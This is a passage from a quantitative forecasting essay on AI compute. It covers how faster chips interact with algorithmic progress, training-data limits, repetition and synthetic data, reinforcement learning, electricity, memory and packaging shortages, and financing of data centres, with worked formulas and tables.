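Only the 600-fold total is a measurement. The hardware figure is based on the assumption that speed per dollar grew 30% a year. At 49% a year, chips alone would give about 16-fold and leave 37-fold for everything else, instead of 100-fold. The 49% includes gains from shorter number formats, which Byrnes counts as software, so the size of the hardware contribution also depends on how the forecaster classifies those formats.

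One reader of the essay pointed out that large training runs have reached between 30% and 55% of peak speed since 2019 with no clear upward trend, so software tuning has mostly kept up with larger clusters. That supports the warning about double-counting. The same reader listed many newer techniques that the MIT researchers had not tested, including an optimizer called Muon that may double efficiency. One of the MIT researchers replied that their study covers inventions only up to the first half of 2023. Its finding that most individual inventions contribute little may not hold for later ones.

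### What falling prices reveal

Prices offer another way to separate the two contributions, at least for inference. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running a full benchmark on each model between April 2024 and November 2025. This cost is the number of tokens the model uses multiplied by the price per token, so a model that reasons at length can be expensive to run even if its price per token is low. The price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

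That fall has at least three causes: cheaper hardware, better algorithms and lower profit margins. To remove most of the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues used only open-weight models, which sell at close to cost because any company can run them. They then divided the fall in these models' prices by Rahman's estimate of the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remainder, about threefold a year, to algorithms.

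The estimated algorithmic gain depends on the hardware trend used to calculate it. If the calculation divided by about 1.3 a year, a figure that Barnett and Byrnes both take from Epoch AI's data, using the newer estimate of 1.49 would lower the gain from 3-fold to about 2.6-fold a year. How fast prices fall also varies with the level of performance. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

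This threefold gain applies to inference, so it does not confirm the 2024 study's threefold gain in training. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the inference figure, since small models trained on the outputs of large ones improve whenever the large ones do. The finding is still useful for forecasting how cheaply today's capabilities will spread.

The best models have become more expensive to run even as computing has become cheaper, because developers have used more of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a frontier model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold each year, as models grew and reasoned for longer. At constant cost, scores on the GPQA Diamond benchmark rose only about half as fast as they did without a cost limit.

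### Whether new ideas need larger experiments

Hardware could also affect algorithmic progress at an earlier stage, by limiting which ideas researchers can test. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then adds up the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper.

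Many of the innovations needed little computation. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs. One H100 at 40% utilisation could repeat them in about 28 hours. So researchers could discover the transformer on a small machine, although its full benefit appears only at large scale. Nine of the 36 innovations used negligible computation, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips. Testing ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training data structures among GPUs, used about as much hardware capacity as 50 H100s.

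Barnett finds that limiting researchers to either eight H100s or the total operations used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. This suggests that new ideas would keep appearing if chip progress slowed and, by the same reasoning, that faster chips may not produce many more.

Two things weaken that conclusion. First, Barnett counts only the published experiments, leaving out failed attempts and later tests at full scale. Those tests can be decisive. Alex Paino, who worked on pretraining GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Second, among innovations that needed significant compute, the total compute needed for each grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chip speed per dollar. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, as much as training a large model took a few years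 ago.

The economic question is whether companies can make up for scarce compute by adding researchers. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, researchers and compute are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, so adding one without the other achieves nothing. A simple formula that gives them equal weight is

research output = (½ × compute^r + ½ × labour^r)^(1 ÷ r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

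Suppose a company has ten times the research labour but the same compute. At σ = 0.61, output rises 2.1-fold, and even unlimited labour could only triple the original output. At σ = 2, output rises 4.3-fold, and there is no ceiling. The evidence doesn't settle which case is closer. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that estimates by Whitfill and Wu range from fixed proportions to easy substitution.

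### Chips that do the research

Chips now supply some of the research labour that only people used to provide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

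The agents' success varies a lot with the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code. The Rundown AI reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful attempts at longer tasks, of four to eight hours, and that OpenAI's success charts leave out uncertain outcomes.

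OpenAI also found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. But its researchers also had more compute, which The Rundown AI notes makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. Hardware could have raised the number in two ways, by running more experiments and by running the agents that set them up.

Tadepalli's model gives a way to estimate how much research a faster inference chip adds. Let L be human labour, X the labour that AI agents could supply, and α the share of research tasks they can do. As long as the agents' labour isn't spread too thinly over those tasks,

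research output = (α^(1 ÷ σ) × X^r + (1 − α)^(1 ÷ σ) × L^r)^(1 ÷ r)

with r defined as before. The table assumes that agents can do half of the tasks and uses Tadepalli's main value for σ, 0.61. Output is 1 with people alone.

| Agents' labour, compared with people's | Research output | With chips 1.5 times as fast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.0 | 2.4 | 21% |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 4.6 | 7% |
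| Unlimited | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0% |

Faster chips help less and less as the tasks that only people can currently do limit overall progress. More capable models raise that limit by taking over some of those tasks.

More research output doesn't guarantee a steady pace of progress, because good ideas become harder to find. Computer chess is a useful older comparison because engineers can run old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones, to measure the contributions of software and hardware separately. In a 2024 estimate that Tadepalli cites, Erdil and colleagues found that each doubling of the total research effort on chess software made it about 1.8 times as efficient, which is 0.83 doublings of efficiency. The plausible range is 0.53 to 1.12 doublings. A figure below 1 means that software progress would slow down if AI did the research on a fixed stock of chips, because each round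 of improvement would add too little research capacity for the next to come as quickly.

For today's AI, Tadepalli estimates 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, which is too wide to tell whether progress would speed up or slow down. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of algorithmic progress, which Tadepalli puts at about 2.5-fold a year by combining several studies, including *The Price of Progress*. The model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments or for training the next model, so a shortage of chips could slow progress even if the true figure is above 1.

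## Checking whether there is enough data

A faster chip leads to a better model only if the developer has enough text to go with the extra computing. In the usual recipe, developers split extra compute about equally between a larger model and more text. By the six-operations rule, with the standard 20 tokens per parameter,

text needed, in tokens = √(20 × training compute ÷ 6)

Ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the text. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, demand for text will grow about 2.2-fold a year. The supply of web text grows only about 3% a year, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues note in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

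| Training run | FLOP | Text needed, trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier run in late 2026, lower estimate | 5 × 10^26 | 41 |
| Frontier run in late 2026, higher estimate | 3 × 10^27 | 100 |
| 100 times the lower estimate | 5 × 10^28 | 410 |

### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that roughly half came from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from the same text several times raised it by a further factor of 2 to 5.

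Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a revised estimate under the same title. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens, and the median in their simulations is 510 trillion. They think 10% to 40% of this text is good enough for training, and that repeating it in training makes it equivalent to 3 to 5 times as much. Their central estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, which is roughly what a fifth of the text would come to if used three times. The 90% confidence interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

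They expected developers to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If training runs grow fivefold each year from the two estimates for late 2026, they would reach that size between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029. Developers could run short of text sooner, because many train a smaller model on more text than the recipe calls for to make the finished model cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B used about ten times the recommended amount.

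The published sizes of training sets have recently stopped growing. In Epoch AI's data, they grew about a hundredfold in five years, from 0.37 trillion tokens for GPT-3 to 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for DeepSeek's largest model, and *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports 15.1 trillion for the largest of six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi.

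This plateau doesn't mean that text has run out. DeepSeek's model uses 49 billion parameters per token, so it trained on about 670 tokens for each of those parameters. At the standard ratio, the same text would be enough for a model 34 times as large, trained with 34 times the compute. This is a rough estimate because the ratio comes from models that use every parameter for every token.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk claiming that AI training has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that the world has reached "peak data". Musk's claim is hard to reconcile with the estimates above, since even 10% of the indexed web is more text than Qwen3 or DeepSeek's model was trained on. Bengio and colleagues estimate that there are only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text. However, this matches the 2022 estimate that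 Villalobos and colleagues have since revised, and Qwen3's training set is already more than three times as large.

Particular kinds of text can be scarce even when the total is large. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as scarce.

### If the text stays fixed

A developer with no more text to train on can put all the extra compute into a larger model. The corrected Chinchilla scaling law estimates how much performance this loses compared with also adding text, if the original model had the best balance of parameters and text.

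| Increase in training compute | Cut in reducible error, with more text | Cut with the same text |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 10 times | 34% | 28% |
| 100 times | 56% | 41% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 51% |

A shortage of text would hardly affect the gain from one generation of chips, but it would matter over several, because about half of the reducible error comes from limited text and a larger model can't remove it. By this formula, even an infinitely large model trained on limited text would improve only as much as a model with enough text would from 57 times the compute. Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at roughly 100 times the compute. A larger model also costs more to run.

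### Training on the same text again

Developers can also repeat their text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to see how well this works. One model went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that went through 178 billion tokens once. Repetition kept helping until about 16 passes, after which the gains faded quickly. They fitted this formula:

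effective text = unique text × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−extra passes ÷ 15)))

Training on the same text four times is therefore as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much unique text. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and the limit is 16 times, however many passes are made.

Newer work is less optimistic about heavy repetition. The 2023 formula can't represent overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty to the loss. In its simplest form, it is proportional to

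extra passes × parameters ÷ unique tokens

Developers can therefore train a larger model with fewer passes over the same text, which matters because faster chips encourage them to train larger models. In one test, with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the 2023 formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text better. Lovelace and colleagues also found that much stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small, cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%.

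Chai and Xiong (2026) found in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* that a second pass over text is worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. Repeated text falls to half the value of fresh text after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. When they kept the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

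A forecaster can reasonably treat a second pass over the data as almost as useful as new data, and the third and fourth passes as still worthwhile, though all these models were far smaller than today's frontier models. Four passes would cover about a year and a half of growth in demand for data. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the benefit twice.

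Kim and colleagues studied how well a model could perform if a developer had unlimited compute but a fixed amount of text, in their case only 200 million tokens. With the usual settings, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, but raising weight decay to as much as about 30 times the usual value made larger models better again. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions helped further. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method, even with unlimited compute. Distilling eight of the models into one small model kept 83% of the gain from averaging, so users wouldn't have to run them all.

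For frontier models, a 5.17-fold saving in data would cover about two years of growth in demand for it. But the figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models, and DeepSeek's training set is about 165,000 times as large as the one used to estimate it.

The value of repetition also depends on the method and the stage of training. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) finds that diffusion models, which learn to fill in many missing words at once, do better than autoregressive models when text is scarce. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, when fine-tuning on long worked solutions, repeating a few examples works better than using more examples for the same number of training steps.

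### Turning computing into data

**Filtering** uses computing to select the most useful text, but leaves the developer with less text to train on. In an experiment cited by Villalobos and colleagues, Marion and colleagues removed duplicates from web text and scored the rest by how well a language model could predict it. They got the best results by discarding about half of the remaining text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helps mainly with noisy collections.

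**Synthetic text** is text that a model writes for training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the best controlled test of it in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text and had it rewrite the same pages as mathematical explanations, questions and answers, tables and tutorials. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At all four model sizes tested, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture beat the best run on the originals alone.

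Rewriting a token takes about two-thirds as much computing as training on it, and Roberts and colleagues counted this computing in each budget. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites was 13% when there was enough compute for three passes over the original text, and 71% when there was enough for 24 passes. Faster chips should therefore make synthetic text more useful.

Rewrites helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but with general question answering only at budgets above six passes. They helped less when the researchers started from a different web collection. The method also relied partly on a stronger model, which rewrote the 1,000 documents used to train the rewriting model.

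Developers already use synthetic text on a large scale. The *K2-Horizon* team generated about 10 trillion tokens of it for pretraining, and four of their models share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens.

**Reinforcement learning** generates data from a model's own attempts at tasks, so faster chips can produce more data. The developer supplies a task and a way to check the result, together called a training environment. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports a run in which a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on mathematics problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps, then levelled off at 50% to 54% after about 150.

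Part of this gain came from learning to finish an answer properly, since the share of attempts without a valid answer fell from 41% to 3%. But this can't explain much of the gain, because the success rate would have reached only about 12% if the additional valid answers had been right as often as the earlier ones.

By step 460 the model had made about 471,000 attempts, and the last two-thirds of them had brought little further improvement. A fixed set of problems can run out of useful lessons because the algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them succeed or all of them fail, it has nothing to learn from. With k attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a useful comparison is

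1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts give an 8% chance of at least one correct solution, and 64 attempts give a 47% chance. Extra computing can therefore make hard problems useful, but it doesn't help with problems the model can't solve at all. The developer also needs harder problems as the model improves.

Good problems can be scarce. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes one of Nvidia's sources, a set of 2,847 difficult programming problems, each with an automatic grader. Nvidia trains in batches of 8,192 with 16 attempts per problem. If the batch size counts attempts, each batch covers 512 problems, and training on this set alone would start repeating problems in the sixth batch. Repeating a problem does less harm than repeating text, because the model produces new attempts each time. *SETA* (2026), which trains agents to work in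 a computer terminal, makes 40 passes over its tasks.

### Where more computing stops helping

These methods work best when a computer can tell good output from bad. Bengio and colleagues warn that synthetic data is riskier for creative writing, strategic planning and forming scientific hypotheses. If nobody can reliably remove the errors, each generation of models trains on the errors of the last and adds its own, a process called model collapse. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated web pages from its training text to reduce this risk. A second model could judge the output, but Bengio and colleagues call this largely theoretical when no correct answer is available.

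Models can also become repetitive even when the checking works. When the *K2-Horizon* team trained their smallest model on mathematics, its output lost too much variety, so they alternated mathematics with programming. Long training on multi-step tasks made two other small models prone to repeating themselves in loops, and correcting this took another stage of training. In these cases, more attempts of the same kind would have added little.

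Real-world experiments add a different limit, which is the time they take. Suppose a model needs 471,000 attempts, as in the mathematics run, but each attempt is a one-day laboratory experiment. A laboratory that runs 100 experiments at a time would need almost 13 years. Chips ten times as fast would not shorten this unless they also reduced the number of experiments needed.

### A test for a data bottleneck

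For any capability, a forecaster can ask whether more computing can produce more useful training signal. The answer depends mostly on who or what checks the results, and how quickly.

| | Mathematics | Software | Developing a battery material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new tasks | Models can write new problems | Models can adapt existing programs | Models can suggest materials |
| Check | Known answer or proof checker | Automated tests | Physical experiment |
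| Typical time per check | Seconds | Seconds to hours | Days to months |
| More signal from more computing? | Yes | Yes, where tests are good | Mainly through simulation |

In mathematics, a forecaster can assume that a shortage of data will barely reduce the gains from faster hardware. A model can generate solutions and a computer can discard the wrong ones, so a shortage of mathematical text matters less. Choosing which questions are worth asking is harder to score, so AI could improve at it more slowly than at proving theorems.

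Software development has enough data when good automated tests exist. After someone repairs a known fault, for example, the program either works or doesn't. Tests are much less informative about whether a design will be easy to maintain or whether the customer asked for the right thing. Large programs can also take a long time to test, and faster AI chips don't shorten that time.

Researchers developing a new battery material mostly lack enough data. More computing can help a model learn from published results, simulate candidates and choose better experiments. If better choices halve the number of experiments, the work takes half as long. That is valuable, but it is a much smaller speedup than one might expect from the increase in computing.

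Robots can practise quickly in simulation, but only the skills that carry over to real objects are useful. Bengio and colleagues expect physical tasks to lag behind because robots have trouble applying what they learn to new tasks. For both robots and laboratories, the number of machines available to run real trials may predict progress better than the speed of the newest chip.

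## Checking power, memory and factory capacity

A developer with enough data still needs electricity to run new chips and factories to make them. If a site's power supply is fixed, a forecast can start from

site speed = power in watts × FLOP/s per watt

When a site's power supply is fixed, its computing capacity can grow only as fast as operations per watt improve. A chip with twice the speed and twice the power draw adds no capacity, because the site can run only half as many.

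### Four years at one gigawatt

Rahman (2024) found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of leading GPUs and TPUs in 16-bit arithmetic has doubled about every two years. For whole AI supercomputers, including networks and cooling, Pilz and colleagues estimate an improvement of 34% a year. Their 90% confidence interval of 25% to 43% includes Rahman's 40%, so the two figures may well describe the same trend. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips. Cooling and power conversion already wasted little energy, and improvements there added less than 5% a year.

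GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so more efficient GPUs directly reduce only that part of the total. If a new GPU needed half the energy per operation and everything else needed as much as before, total energy per operation would fall by 20%. The real saving should be larger, since a chip that uses less energy also needs less cooling.

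The table shows a one-gigawatt site that starts at 1,500 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic, about the capacity of Colossus 2. The last column shows the computing capacity of the world's largest site if that capacity keeps doubling every seven months.

| Years from now | Fixed power, 34% a year | Fixed power, 40% a year | Largest site, current trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 2,010 | 2,100 | 4,900 |
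| 2 | 2,690 | 2,940 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 4,840 | 5,760 | 174,000 |

After four years, the fixed site is 3.2 to 3.8 times as fast. Training compute now grows fivefold a year, so it increases by the same factor in nine or ten months.

Today's growth depends on building more and larger sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while computing capacity has doubled every seven. Together, these rates imply that efficiency improved about 43% a year, close to Rahman's figure, and that extra power supplied about 70% of the growth in capacity on a logarithmic scale.

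Even the speedups in the fixed-power columns are high estimates, because they apply only if the owner replaces every chip. If chips improve by 34% a year and the owner replaces a quarter of them each year, the site would be only 2.2 times as fast after four years. The owner of an older building may also have to rebuild its cooling and wiring before installing new chips. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027.

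A site with fixed power can still do much more useful work each year. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. Better chips account for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 7 for better software and models. But users keep moving to harder tasks, such as agents and video generation, which can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text.

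### How far ordinary silicon can go

The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to

capacitance × voltage²

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers could lower the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so a denser chip drew little extra power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the end of Dennard scaling as the end of "automatic" progress, in which speed rose without large changes in power.

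Voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. At room temperature, cutting the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold takes at least 60 millivolts, so a chip with a very low operating voltage can't switch its transistors off properly. Voltage could still fall somewhat. Going from 0.7 volts to 0.5 would halve the switching energy, though the transistors would switch more slowly. The other savings have to come from smaller transistors, shorter wires, fewer bits per number and less overhead.

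*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient ordinary silicon processors could become by adding up the minimum energy for switching transistors, charging the wires between them and leakage. Its central estimate is a limit about 200 times the efficiency of processors at the time. If efficiency improved by 40% a year, processors would reach that limit in about 16 years, around 2039.

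Progress will probably slow well before it reaches the ceiling. In Dally's account of Nvidia's gains, most of the overhead around each operation is already gone, and smaller transistors contributed only about 10% a year. If only that 10% remained, the one-gigawatt site would become less than 1.5 times as fast in four years. A forecaster can reasonably use 34% to 40% for the next generation or two. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit training would add a one-time gain.

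### How tight electricity is in 2026

According to Epoch AI, AI data centres worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. The IEA, which measures the energy used by all data centres, expects consumption to rise from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity, with consumption at AI-focused sites tripling.

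If AI data centres use three times as much energy by 2030, as the IEA projects, and efficiency improves 34% a year, they could do 13 times as much computing, which is growth of 67% a year. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. Either sales growth will slow sharply or the IEA's projection is too low.

Epoch AI's extrapolation is much higher. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if trends continue. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours works out at an average of 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres combined, including those not used for AI. The IEA kept its projection close to the previous year's because shortages of energy equipment and chips make faster growth before 2030 less likely, though it thinks growth could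 be faster after that.

The power shortage is mostly a shortage of grid connections. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to get it to data centres. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, developers can wait up to seven years for a supply, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. In 2025 the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Its latest *World Energy Outlook* gives a stronger warning that data-centre investment is pushing grids towards their limits, according to 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026).

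Many American developers have turned to generating their own power from natural gas. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the pipeline of such projects at 47 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Microsoft signed deals for over 5 gigawatts of on-site generating capacity this year, and that Google, long reluctant to use on-site gas, is installing 930 megawatts of turbines at one campus.

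Most of the proposed on-site gas capacity doesn't exist yet. About a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had started clearing land or building, and the agency expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be running by 2030. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of the agency's findings, lists 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity as proposed and 5.6 gigawatts as under construction. A site that relies on its own gas also needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand, because the supply has to be reliable and AI workloads can swing by more than half of a server's rated power within a second.

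Construction itself is fairly quick. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build, counting from when it sees land clearing or construction begin. This count can leave out years of waiting for permits and a grid connection.

### Whether money can buy the power

Some analysts expect electricity to slow or halt the growth of AI computing before 2030. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated the power needs of the leading AI supercomputer to 9 gigawatts in June 2030, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. They thought the 2 million chips and $200 billion of hardware it would require were achievable by then, and concluded that power would probably be the main constraint. CSIS says the largest cloud companies already lack the electricity to run all their chips. In 2025, Anthropic expected American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028,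 although US electricity demand had grown less than 1% a year for two decades.

Ostrovsky thinks supply will probably keep up because energy is cheap compared with chips. A rough calculation supports his point about cost. Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware for 300 megawatts, or about $23 billion per gigawatt, and Pilz and colleagues allow another $10 billion per gigawatt for the buildings. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt of electricity costs $0.7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. Doubling the electricity price would raise the five-year total by only about 10%.

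Waiting for power is expensive, however. If $23 billion of chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one month wastes about $390 million, which is more than six months of electricity costs. This explains why xAI rented portable gas generators for its Memphis site instead of waiting for the grid.

Money can also buy ways around the grid's limits. Grids have spare capacity except in a few peak hours. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that American grids could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down during those hours, cutting their annual energy use by 0.25%. That cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year. He adds that data centres would already be cutting back at peak times if it were easy.

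The size of individual sites is a separate problem. If the largest AI site doubles its power every year, it will pass the capacity of the largest American power plant, about 7 gigawatts, in late 2029. Developers could then spread one training run over several sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

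So far the evidence fits the money argument better. At a doubling every year, Colossus's 300 megawatts in March 2025 would grow to about 950 megawatts in November 2026, and Colossus 2 has 946. Growth looks slower after that, because Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the record will have grown 2.5-fold in 14 months, compared with fourfold on the recent trend.

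The argument is also weaker for the whole industry than for one company. A rich buyer can outbid others for a gas turbine, but higher bids don't increase the total supply until manufacturers expand their factories, which they have been cautious about doing. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and the wait is now about five years. Power shortages are therefore more likely to delay growth than to stop it, and smaller buyers are likely to face the longest delays.

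### Memory, packaging and factories

The IEA reported in April 2026 that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had developed over the previous six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Kauf also lists advanced packaging as a bottleneck. This step joins processors and memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring.

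A faster chip can make these shortages worse if it uses more of the scarce input. When one input limits production,

gain in total speed = gain in speed per chip ÷ increase in that input per chip

Suppose a new chip is 2.5 times as fast as the old one.

| What is scarce | Amount per chip, compared with the old one | Gain in total speed |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 1.5 times | 1.67 times |
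| Electricity | 1.6 times | 1.56 times |
| Money | 1.9 times | 1.32 times |
| Packaging area | 2 times | 1.25 times |

The advertised gain is the same in every row, but a forecaster who knows that packaging is the limit should expect only half of it. The scarcest input can change before the chip ships, so the calculation is worth doing for each input.

FLOP/s can also be a poor measure of what the extra memory adds. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

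Lead times show how soon each shortage could ease.

| Input | Lead time in years | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of GPUs | 0.5 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| High-end memory | 1 to 2 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Gigawatt data centre | 2.1 | Epoch AI, 2026 |
| Major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Transformers for the power supply | 2 to 3 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Large power plant | 2 to 3 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
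| New leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Gas turbines | 5 | *The IEA Weighs in* |
| Grid supply, Northern Virginia | up to 7 | CSIS |

The figure for a power plant now looks too low for gas, since the turbine alone takes five years to get. The figure for upgrading a chip factory includes a wait of 12 to 18 months for equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, plus time to install it and raise the share of working chips. A new factory takes about three years to build, often after long preparation.

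Epoch AI argued in 2025 that these delays would slow the growth of computing. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, so they pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion first, see what it earns and then decide on the next. Each tenfold step needs larger projects, which adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI's stock of computing was growing about 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The longer delays would push that date to about 2035.

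Some later evidence points the other way. The 2025 analysis projected that the Hyperion site would exceed 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Chip factories are also evidently still raising output quickly. The total computing power of the TPUs shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

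Training compute grows fivefold a year, but the total computing power of new chips grows only 2.5-fold, so the largest runs have to double their share of new chips each year or last longer. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that leading companies could keep up fivefold growth for another one or two years by moving chips from other work to training. After that, training compute would have to grow at a rate closer to that of the total chip supply.

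### Paying for the expansion

America's largest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or 2% of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The IEA put the largest companies' capital spending at over $400 billion in 2025 and expected it to rise 75% in 2026. Three more years of 75% growth would bring spending to about 10% of American GDP in 2029. Companies would need enormous returns to justify spending that much, so growth will probably slow before then, even if factories and grids can keep up.

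Data-centre projects have also become too large for companies to fund from their own resources. The IEA warns that the pace of construction now depends on lenders and investors, and therefore on how much they expect AI to earn. A fall in their confidence could slow growth within months, much faster than a new factory could speed it up. If spending stopped growing, the computing power that companies buy each year would still rise by about 49%, in line with improvements in speed per dollar. That is close to the 34% to 40% rise for a site with fixed power, and both are far below today's 2.5-fold increase.

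### Horinger, where chips are scarce

At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, energy is plentiful but chips are scarce. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the centre's size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can use. Blurred, coloured traces showed that the units' fans were turning.

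Four buildings have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three are running, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that they use 170 megawatts, given that about 76% of racks in the area are occupied. The fourth should open in December 2026.

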